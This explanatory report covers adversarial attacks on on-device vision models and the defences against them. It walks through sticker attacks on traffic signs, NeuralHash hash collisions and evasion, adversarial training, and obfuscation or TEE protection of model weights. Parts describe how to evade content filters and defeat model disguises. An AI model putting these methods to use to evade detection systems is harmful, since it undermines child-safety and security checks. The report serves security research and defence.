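If the chance of success in each of five stretches is 50%, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and inserting succeeds 97% of the time. The table applies the first formula to white-box attacks on academic models. It gives success rates in per cent, and the last column averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and several storage times.

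| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 42 | 10 | 24 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 7 |
| SIB | 85 | 57 | 82 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 45 |
| FTE | 89 | 57 | 14 | 3 | 48 | 75 | 48 | 5 |

Memorisation can't explain all the failures on real cars, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack. The only car that the researchers fooled did have it. Many of the other failures probably happened because the attacks didn't transfer from the surrogate to an unknown model.

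The slow driving may also have made hiding harder than it would be on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and at 30 mph it takes fewer than four. If an attack has a 90% chance of working in any one second, the formula gives it a 10% chance of lasting 22 seconds and a 66% chance of lasting four. The formula somewhat underestimates the chance of hiding, because it treats the stretches as independent, whereas a sticker that works at one distance probably has a better than average chance of working at the next.

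False signs may be a greater danger than hidden ones. For SIB, the researchers calculated a transfer success rate of 64% for inserting a sign and 12% for hiding one. Both rates come from academic models, and the researchers did not test false signs on the four cars.

### An umbrella against drones

An experiment on drones had better results. Some camera drones automatically follow a chosen person, and *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that draws such a drone closer. One pattern worked on three commercial drones. None of them reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so the umbrella's shape alone did not cause the effect. A second pattern of similar brightness, computed on a different tracking model, also failed. The choice of surrogate model therefore mattered as much as it did for the cars.

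The effect weakened significantly only when the umbrella pointed about 30 degrees away from the camera. An attacker can keep an umbrella aimed at the drone but can't adjust a pattern stuck on a road sign for each passing car.

### NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded photos to iCloud. The phone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo with a model called NeuralHash and compare it, in encrypted form, with a database of fingerprints from child safety organisations. Unlike an ordinary file hash, this fingerprint is supposed to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

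NeuralHash shrinks the photo to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network based on MobileNetV3 reduces it to a list z of 128 numbers. Multiplying z by a fixed matrix B gives 96 numbers, and the sign of each one becomes a bit:

hᵢ = 1 if (Bz)ᵢ is positive, otherwise 0

The NeuralHash model was already on people's phones, under disguised names in iOS 14.3. On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a way to extract and rebuild it. Within hours, someone else had produced two different images with the same hash, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reports and reactions from that week.

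Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then tested such collisions using the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for Apple's secret database. For each of 10,000 other photos, they picked the closest hash in the database and used gradients to alter the photo, aiming to flip every bit of its hash that differed. This worked for 91% of the photos, after an average of about 1,200 steps. Many of the altered photos had patches of odd colour, some of them conspicuous.

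Framing someone would have taken more than a collision. Apple (2021) had published a security review in which its servers could not decrypt anything until an account had about 30 matches. A second, independent hash would then check the matching pictures to reject adversarial ones, and a person would look at whatever remained. An attacker would have needed real hashes from the database, about 30 colliding pictures that could pass both checks, and a way to get them into the victim's iCloud library. Apple also replied that the extracted model was not the final version, but Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

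Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concluded that the collision changed little, but noted that Apple's second hash would help only if pictures that collided under NeuralHash rarely collided under the second hash too. Outsiders couldn't check this because Apple kept it secret.

Avoiding detection was much easier than framing someone. Early tests found that NeuralHash did not tolerate cropping or rotation, according to *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), and a user could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found NeuralHash notably robust to black-box evasion, but someone with the extracted model can also use white-box methods.

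Apple delayed the plan on 3 September 2021 (Fortune, 2021) and abandoned it in December 2022. The collisions may have contributed, but the evidence suggests that other reasons mattered more. In a letter explaining the decision, Apple (2023) cited the risk of mass surveillance, new openings for data thieves and cases of innocent people being accused on other platforms, but did not mention adversarial images.

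According to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 conference paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on every Apple device and its current purpose is undisclosed. The researchers found several pairs of different faces with identical hashes among about 65,000 unaltered photos. With an ideal 96-bit hash, it would take about 280 trillion photos to expect a collision. The 65,000 photos form about two billion pairs, so any given pair is still very unlikely to collide, but a system that scanned billions of photos would raise false alarms even without an attacker. Apple reproduced the results and told the researchers it was investigating solutions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe these as the first natural collisions found in NeuralHash, although Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow had reported two in ImageNet in August 2021.

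### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), including people from Meta and the security company Norton, argued that criminals rarely use the methods common in research papers. They cited abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) examines 100 phishing pages made by real attackers that got past a company's commercial machine-learning detector. The attackers' tricks included blurred logos and strange background patterns. It is uncertain how they chose these tricks, but such tricks don't require computing a gradient.

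Many supposed real-world attacks were carried out as research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

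ATLAS includes at least one serious fraud against face verification. Starting in 2018, two people in China got into a local tax system by replacing a phone's camera feed with videos made from purchased photos of other people's faces. They collected about $77 million through fake invoices. The tool for passing Discord's age check works on the same principle. Giving the model a false face is easier than perturbing a real one, because the attacker needs no gradients and no printed pattern that works in different lighting. Resistance to small perturbations doesn't stop this attack, since the model correctly recognises the face it is given, even though that face isn't in front of the camera.

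There are simpler ways to attack other targets too. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or remove it. An adversarial sticker has an advantage only if human drivers must still be able to read the sign. Even an attacker who wants a precisely altered file can search for one without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best.

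The argument that real attackers don't use gradients is weaker for on-device models than for the systems researchers usually apply it to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. One reason it gives is that attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients, but a phone's owner can if the model file is readable. The lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence on phones, because a filter that runs entirely on the device may not send the vendor any record of the pictures it misses.

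Computing an attack also takes less work than it used to. After rebuilding the model with REOM, Guyomard's team needed fewer than 30 lines of code to attack SafetyCore. AI coding tools can probably do much of the remaining work. This helps attackers most where delivery is already easy, since it doesn't solve physical problems such as making a sticker work in the rain. Content filters are the most likely target, because the sender controls the file, can test it on their own phone, and needs the picture to look the same to the recipient.

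## Can a small model be trained to resist?

Developers can train a phone-sized model to resist adversarial examples, but the protection is partial and the training makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The main method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer under attack. Researchers measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

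An ordinary image classifier usually has a robust accuracy of about zero. Adversarial training can raise this to about 50% for a phone-sized model on tiny images. On larger photos, models that fit on a phone reach 25% to 50%, and only when the perturbation limit is halved.

### Training against the worst case

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, describe adversarial training as a min-max problem, which in its standard form is:

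min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that increases the loss L most. The outer part represents the developer, who chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

In their experiments, one training step starts with 128 pictures. The software alters each one with ten rounds of PGD, moving every colour value by 2 brightness levels per round, up to a total of 8. It then adjusts the weights once to reduce the model's errors. The next step needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. The team used a variant called TRADES, which also counts errors on unaltered pictures, so the developer can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

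Each PGD round takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A training step with ten rounds therefore needs 11 such pairs of passes, including one for the weight update, instead of one. Training for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in batches of 128, takes about 1.3 million pairs instead of 117,000.

The vendor does the extra computation for adversarial training only once. The finished model has the same layers as an ordinary one and runs just as fast. An earlier survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite therefore counts adversarial training among the few defences that remain practical on microcontrollers.

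The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. Suppose one input value of the toy detector is on average 10 brightness levels higher in explicit photos than in harmless ones, so it helps tell them apart. An attacker limited to changes of 8 levels can raise it by 8 in a harmless photo and lower it by 8 in an explicit one. The average difference becomes 10 − 16 = −6, so the value is now higher in harmless photos. Adversarial training teaches the detector to ignore this value, which makes it less accurate on unaltered photos.

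Small models tend to lose more accuracy than large ones when trained to resist attacks. A robust model has to classify the original picture and every altered version within the attacker's limit correctly, which requires a more complicated boundary between the categories. A small network has fewer weights to represent that boundary.

### Robust accuracy by model size

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust models. Each model is tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet photos with ε = 4, half the limit that many experiments use. The weight counts are approximate.

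| Model | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on ordinary photos (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| ResNet-50, fast training | 26 | 55.6 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.5 | 38.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 75.9 | 56.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 26 | 76.5 | 0.0 |

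ResNet-18 would easily fit on a phone, since it takes up about 12 MB at 8 bits per weight. But the robust version gets nearly half of ordinary photos wrong, which is too many for almost all products. Without adversarial training, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 classify about 70%, 76% and 78% of ordinary photos correctly. Adversarial training lowered their accuracy by about 17, 12 and 10 percentage points, with the smallest model losing the most. The same research team trained all three, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

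Design and training can matter more than size. ConvNeXt-T is only slightly larger than ResNet-50, but its robust accuracy is 14 points higher. ConvNeXt-L has seven times as many weights as ConvNeXt-T and gains only another 8 points. A vendor with room for a 29 MB model would probably do better to choose a newer design than to enlarge an old one. Reducing the computation spent on training also lowers robust accuracy. The "fast" ResNet-50 was trained against a one-step attack, which needs far fewer passes, and its robust accuracy is 9 points lower than the other ResNet-50's.

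In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models in this ranking with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when comparing only models of the same design. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so unranked models may do better.

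RobustBench's ImageNet table includes no models from the MobileNet family, which many phone apps use. Mousavi and colleagues tested MobileNetV3, which has 4.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. After adversarial training, it classified 80.0% of ordinary pictures and 48.6% of attacked ones correctly. A ResNet-50 with more than five times as many weights scored 84.7% and 52.6%. On CIFAR-100, the small model was slightly more robust than the large one, classifying 27.2% of attacked pictures correctly compared with 25.8%.

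These figures are probably a few points too high, because the team tested with 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the results are weak evidence of how well MobileNetV3 would protect a filter that checks photos.

### What the training leaves out

Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of changes included in its training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that a model can overfit to the attack used in training. Training that caps how much each colour value can change also excludes stickers, which can change colour values by more than the cap allows.

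*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two robust ImageNet models on pictures far outside the cap, generated so that the models disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two models' labels. Each model agreed with people's choices only about half the time, no better than guessing, even though the people usually agreed with one another.

Adversarially trained models can also be worse at handling fog. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but a company that makes car cameras would need to test fog separately.

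*Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better surrogates for attacking other models. A vendor that hardens its phone model could therefore make its server model easier to attack.

### Shrinking a robust model

Developers can train a large robust model and then transfer some of its robustness to a small one. In robust distillation, the small model S learns to imitate the large model T on both ordinary and altered pictures. The version that Mousavi and colleagues used minimises:

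(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x + δ), T(x))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets how much the altered pictures count. During training, the attack searches for the δ that pushes the small model's output furthest from the large model's output on the original picture. The large model's probabilities, such as 70% cat and 25% dog, give the small model more information than a label alone.

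| Model | Training | Ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Adversarial training alone | 80.0 | 48.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | Robust distillation | 81.2 | 50.5 |
| MobileNetV3 variant | ProARD | 80.6 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training alone | 84.7 | 52.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Robust distillation | 86.0 | 52.6 |

Distillation improved MobileNetV3 by only one or two points. ProARD mainly helps vendors that support many devices by reducing the computing time needed for training. It trains one large network from which a developer can extract more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones without retraining. For 50 types of device, this reduced computing time by a factor of 60. The extracted MobileNetV3 was 0.4 points more robust than the distilled one, but had 25% more weights.

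Ordinary pruning may remove weights that matter little for normal pictures but a lot under attack. Robustness-aware pruning instead chooses which weights to remove by their effect on the adversarial loss:

min_m E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_{w⊙m}(x + δ), y) ]

Here m is a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to delete, and the developer fixes how many ones it may contain. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, a model pruned with HYDRA, a method of this kind, has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 59.5% for an unpruned model of the same design. The table doesn't give the share of weights that HYDRA removed, so this is weak evidence about how many weights a developer can safely remove.

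Quantisation-aware adversarial training simulates the phone's rounding while computing attacks and updating the weights, so the model learns to resist attacks under the same rounding it will have on the phone. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes randomly varying the number of bits during training, mainly to improve resistance to adversarial patches, which are visible patterns confined to one part of a picture.

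### Does quantisation itself protect a model?

Results on quantisation appear to conflict because researchers have tested different attacks and bit widths.

| Attack | Precision of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to many pixels | 2 and 4 bits | More accurate than the full-precision model |
| Larger changes to many pixels | Low-bit models | Accuracy falls faster than at full precision |
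| Patches made on a 32-bit model | 2, 4 and 8 bits | Patches still transfer well |
| Examples made on a surrogate of an 8-bit model | 8 bits | Attack transfers about equally well to the 8-bit and full-precision models |
| DIVA, which targets differences between versions | 8 bits | Fools the compressed model while the original stays right |

The first three results come from *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*. Hao and colleagues designed DIVA. The surrogate result comes from *Breaking TinyML* (2026), which attacked models on 8-bit hardware. Its method needed a one-time set of 50,000 queries to build the surrogate, whereas black-box attacks succeeded more often but needed thousands of queries for every picture. The paper also concludes that its attack is weaker on full-precision models, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the examples transfer equally well.

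Rounding removes a perturbation from some colour values and enlarges it in others. At 4 bits, a colour value can take only 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker adds 8 to each value, about half round to the same level as before and the rest jump by 17, so the average change is still about 8.

Rounding removes the gradient, but an attacker can get around that with a surrogate or a rebuilt model. *Breaking TinyML* attributes the failure of some earlier attacks on quantised models to the missing gradient. Very low precision may still give some protection against weak pixel attacks, but a vendor shouldn't rely on 8-bit quantisation as a defence.

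### Defences that act while the model runs

A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and try to stop adversarial inputs as they arrive. Input purification cleans each picture before the model processes it, for instance by compressing it or passing it through a network that removes noise. A detector is a second model that checks inputs for signs of tampering.

Both can stop an attack that ignores them. But someone who owns the phone can study the purifier or detector as well as the classifier. If D is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises:

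L(f(x + δ), y) − c · D(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. When the defence uses a purifier, the attacker calculates the gradient through the purifier and the classifier together.

Ensembles combine the answers of several models, in the hope that one perturbation won't fool them all. The RobustBench results suggest that this is a poor use of a phone's memory. An ensemble of three ResNet-50s has a robust accuracy of 51.6% on CIFAR-10, while a single, smaller network of the ResNet-18 type reaches 58.5% after training on extra computer-generated pictures. MixedNUTS combines two large networks, a robust one and a more accurate ordinary one. On ImageNet it classifies 81.5% of ordinary photos correctly, about 3 points more than the best single robust model, but its robust accuracy is about 1 point lower.

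Randomised defences change the input or the model slightly each time the model runs. An attacker can average the gradient over many random versions, the same method used to make stickers that work in different lighting. The attacker can also repeat the same attack until it works. If an altered picture gets past a random filter 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

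Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and picks the most common result. But if one pass takes 10 milliseconds, 100 copies take a second, and the extra work drains the battery.

These computing requirements are estimates based on the number of calculations. Mousavi and colleagues, for example, compare models by their number of arithmetic operations because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. This research includes few measurements of delay or energy use on real phones.

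### Giving each device a different model

Giving every phone a different model might stop an attack developed on one from working on others, but it is difficult to make the models different enough. Hong and colleagues found that attacks made on a separately trained MobileNetV2 still had about 70% of the effect of a direct attack. If a vendor shipped ten variants in equal numbers, and an attack on one always worked on that variant and 70% of the time on the others, the attack would work on 10% + 90% × 70% = 73% of phones. An attacker could also buy several phones and design one perturbation for all their variants.

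ProARD's many small networks probably wouldn't stop attacks from transferring, because they share weights. In tests by Hong's team, attacks transferred almost perfectly from networks that were similarly cut from a shared parent. Similarity-unpairing, which trains two models to have different gradients, is more promising but unreliable. Each variant would also need its own testing and updates. Neither approach stops owners who attack the model on their own phone.

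Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may reduce transfer with less computation. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) tested this on MobileNetV2 in a distributed training set-up.

| Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, transfer attack (%) | Robust accuracy, query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 79 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 84 | 54 | 42 |
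| 0.08 | 90 | 10 | 31 |

The 0.08 setting gave the best ordinary accuracy but the worst protection against transfer attacks. The middle setting is a reasonable compromise if the attacker has no copy of the model. These results don't cover white-box attacks, so they are less reassuring for a model whose file anyone can read.

### Why many defences looked stronger than they were

Many published defences failed against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, because they had only made the gradient useless, a problem called gradient masking. The model was still easy to fool, but PGD couldn't find the inputs that would fool it.

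For example, suppose a model gives the correct label a logit of 3 and the only other label a logit of 1. Its developer multiplies both by 100. The model's answers stay the same, but the probability of the correct label becomes 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰⁰), which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The calculated gradient is then zero, so PGD stops and the model appears perfectly robust. An attacker who divides the logits by 100 recovers the gradient.

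In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing or misleading. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of their techniques replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, much as REOM does for rounding in phone models.

AutoAttack was an attempt to make such checks routine. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. One PGD version uses a loss that doesn't change when a developer rescales the logits. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Square Attack tries random changes and needs no gradient, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

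Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. Four defences in an early RobustBench ranking had a robust accuracy below 1.5%, although all four models classified at least 89% of ordinary pictures correctly.

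Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. Bunzel lists a version of Swin-L with an added defence called MeanSparse as the most robust ImageNet model, with 62.1% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues rank the same model third, with 58.9%. They aim to report the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, including with adaptive attacks, so a stronger attack probably explains the difference. Their figures for MeanSparse models on the other datasets are also 2 to 3 points lower.

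### The minimum test for a robustness claim

A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues asks researchers to use adaptive attacks, try several different kinds of attack and check that each has run long enough. For a model on a phone, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. State the attacker's goal and the perturbation limit. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs with and without the defence.
2. Attack the quantised file that will ship, together with the code that prepares its input.
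3. Include an attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers from a surrogate. If either beats PGD, the gradients are probably misleading.
4. Run each attack until extra steps stop helping. With a very large perturbation limit, accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the test is faulty.
5. Design at least one attack specifically against the defence, assuming that the attacker has its code.
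6. Measure delay and energy use on the phone.

A model that passes these tests could still fail against a better attack. Certified training aims to produce a model for which a separate program, called a verifier, can prove that no change within the limit alters the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes certified accuracy, the share of inputs with such a proof, from accuracy under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

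The networks in that paper have only seven layers, so their size wouldn't prevent them from running on a phone. But the experiments use small pictures and, for the most varied dataset, allow an attacker to change each pixel by only one brightness level, so the results are far from guaranteeing how a photo filter would behave.

### Why did a review find no defences?

In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 6 of the 17 attack papers were about adversarial attacks, but none of the 44 defence papers were. The other ten of the review's 71 papers are apparently earlier surveys.

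The search method explains part of this imbalance. A paper had to contain one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", in its title, abstract or keywords. The abstract of *ProARD* mentions edge devices but none of those phrases, so the search would have missed it. The reviewers also required papers to focus on running a model, whereas adversarial training happens before the model reaches the phone. Their five categories of defence cover splitting a model, controlling access, obfuscation and trusted hardware, and none of them suits robust training.

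The search for defences also left out the words "adversarial" and "robust". This probably mattered less, because the search for attacks included "adversarial" and the reviewers combined the two sets of results before screening them. The count of zero is also debatable, because the review's text describes one defence, FakeNN, as countering both model theft and adversarial attacks, while its table lists only theft.

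The search terms can't fully explain the gap, though. The survey by Huang and colleagues groups defences for AI on phones into obfuscation, authorisation, trusted hardware and watermarking, with no category for robust training either. Researchers who train robust models mostly test them on standard datasets and powerful computers, while specialists in phone security mostly try to stop model theft. Very few experiments convert a robust model to a phone format, attack the converted file and measure its speed on the device.

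## Does hiding the weights stop the attacks?

Many of the attacks described so far become easier once the attacker can read the model's weights, so developers try to hide the weights. Encrypting the model file isn't enough, because the app has to decrypt the weights to use them. For stronger protection, developers can disguise the model so that its weights are hard to recognise even in memory, or run some or all of it in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

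Either method can make a model harder to steal, although researchers have broken many of the published designs. Neither makes the model more robust. An attacker who can't read the weights can't compute the exact gradient, but can still create adversarial examples using a related model or find them by trial and error.

### Disguising the model in software

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that disguises LiteRT models in five ways. It gives each operation a random name, so that Conv2D, a convolution, might become Tozwyu. It moves the weights from the model file into the runtime's compiled code. It falsifies the file's description of the network structure, adds connections that the model never uses, and inserts extra layers that don't affect the answer. The tool then builds a custom version of the runtime that can run the disguised model. According to the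 survey by Huang and colleagues, the disguise adds about 1% to the running time, but it needs about 20% more memory and makes the app 3 to 60 MB larger.

Several of the same researchers later showed how to defeat this defence. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents DLModelExplorer, an attack tool that observes the custom runtime while the model runs. The random names give little protection, because the runtime uses them to find the code for each operation. The runtime also has to assemble a layer's true weights in memory before using them, and the tool copies them at that point. To find the fake layers, the tool makes each layer in turn pass its input through unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is fake. The tool then works out what the real layers do from the sizes and values of their inputs and outputs.

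The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. On ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from real apps, it recovered 98.76% of the weights and separated real layers from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy.

DynaMO is the disguise that the researchers proposed in response. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a secret number and divides those of a later layer by the same number, so the true weights never have to appear in memory. Suppose a signal passes through a weight of 0.14 and then a weight of 0.30. Together they multiply it by 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.042. If DynaMO halves the first weight and doubles the second, the result is the same:

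0.07 × 0.60 = 0.042

Some of the extra layers now make these corrections, so removing one changes the model's output, and the attacker's test no longer identifies it as extra. Against DynaMO, the share of weights that DLModelExplorer recovered fell to 52.52%, and it identified almost none of the extra layers.

DynaMO used an average of 74.8 MB of memory, 28.1% more than the 58.4 MB used by the undisguised models. Most of the increase comes from the older disguise it builds on, which already used 72.8 MB. On a Xiaomi phone, the average time per input rose by about 1%.

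### What a disguise has to preserve

The 52.52% figure probably overstates DynaMO's protection. The researchers counted a weight as recovered only if its value matched the original, so finding 0.07 in place of 0.14 counted as a failure. But an attacker who copied both altered weights, along with the extra layers, would have a model with the same outputs and gradient as the original. In the example, a small change in the signal changes the output by 0.042 times as much in both models.

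The attacker would still have to work out what every operation does, and DLModelExplorer identified only 58% of operations under DynaMO. However, Zhou and colleagues designed that tool to attack older disguises, and they did not report testing a version adapted to DynaMO, such as one that treats an unfamiliar layer as a simple multiplication and copies it.

Any software disguise has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues point out that the altered weights and operations must still combine into the original function, or the app would give wrong answers. Someone who owns the phone can observe that computation as it runs. CustomDLCoder, another tool in their survey, turns the whole model into C or C++ code, so there is no separate model file to find. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) still compiles weights into the runtime's library, as ModelObfuscator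 did three years earlier, to make analysis take more effort.

Disguising the model files would stop many automated scans, because most large-scale extraction has relied on readable files in standard formats. It is much less useful against someone who wants one particular model and is prepared to write a tool for it.

### Running the whole model in trusted hardware

A TEE can prevent the owner from watching the calculation. On most Android phones it relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a small secure system from the ordinary one. If the entire model runs in the secure system, the owner sees only the inputs and outputs.

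The main difficulty is speed. TEEs usually have little memory and no access to the graphics chip or NPU, and a model run entirely inside one can be up to 50 times slower. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits for language models.

One of the test models, Llama 3 8B, needs about 8 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight, too much for most phones to set aside permanently. The TEE can instead reserve the memory only when a user asks something, but in a simple design this adds 11.6 seconds before the answer starts. Clearing a continuous block of memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, starting the software takes 2.3 and decrypting the weights takes 0.9. Reading the model file takes most of the remaining time.

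TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading and decrypting later layers while it computes the earlier ones, which is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. When the phone has memory to spare, TZ-LLM also keeps the first layers in the TEE between requests, so the next calculation can begin immediately.

Wang and colleagues also gave the TEE access to the NPU. Processing a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds on the main processor, and the NPU was 12.5 times as fast. But ordinary apps need the NPU too, and its full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw that exposes the TEE. The researchers therefore wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts the TEE's own jobs. The full driver still handles scheduling and power.

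They tested the system on an Orange Pi, a small computer with a phone-type processor. Compared with the same model running outside the TEE, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version used the same loading pipeline, though, so a phone that always keeps its model in ordinary memory would probably start faster than either version.

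TZ-LLM is the most convincing of these designs for keeping weights secret, because no weights leave the TEE in readable form. But its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone doesn't encrypt. Those exclusions matter when the attacker owns the phone and can open it. The system also requires changes to the TEE's software and the NPU driver, which an ordinary app developer can't make. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run models in a TEE. For now, this kind of protection is most realistic for a phone maker shipping its own model.

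### Splitting the model between the TEE and the phone

Some designs reduce computing overhead by protecting only the most sensitive part of the model and running the rest on the ordinary graphics chip. DarkneTZ, for example, puts the layers closest to the output in the TEE. Designs like this depend on the exposed layers revealing little about the hidden ones.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, found that the exposed layers reveal a great deal. Their attacker starts with the public model that the developer fine-tuned, replaces as many of its layers as possible with the exposed ones, and trains the result on the protected model's answers to a set of inputs less than 1% the size of the training data.

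The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copy of a ResNet18 that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column gives the average over 12 combinations of model and dataset, relative to the accuracy of a copy made when the TEE hides everything.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy (%) | Relative accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9 | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6 | 3.92 |
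| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9 | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.9 | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6 | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers | 91.6 | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | Small private additions to a public model | 31.4 | 1.23 |
| Whole model hidden | Everything | 19.9 | 1.00 |

SOTER and ShadowNet also disguise the layers they expose, but the attacker recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights. The ratios are large partly because the attacker had very few labelled pictures, so a copy made without any exposed weights did little better than guessing. Even so, hiding one or a few layers gave little protection.

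The exposed layers also leaked information about the training data. When DarkneTZ protected a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the attacker could tell with 81% accuracy whether a picture had been in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hiding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how many are enough. For the AlexNet network, protecting the last layers worked as well as hiding everything once the TEE handled 39% of the calculations on two of the four datasets, but on the other two it had to handle every calculation. A developer would have to repeat this resource-intensive test for every model.

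The researchers traced the problem to developers fine-tuning the whole model on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, every layer may contain private information. TEESlice reverses the order. The developer keeps a public model unchanged, attaches small extra layers called slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. The slices and the public model's non-linear layers run in the TEE, while the graphics chip handles the heavy calculations. The exposed weights contain nothing private because the developer never trained them on private data.

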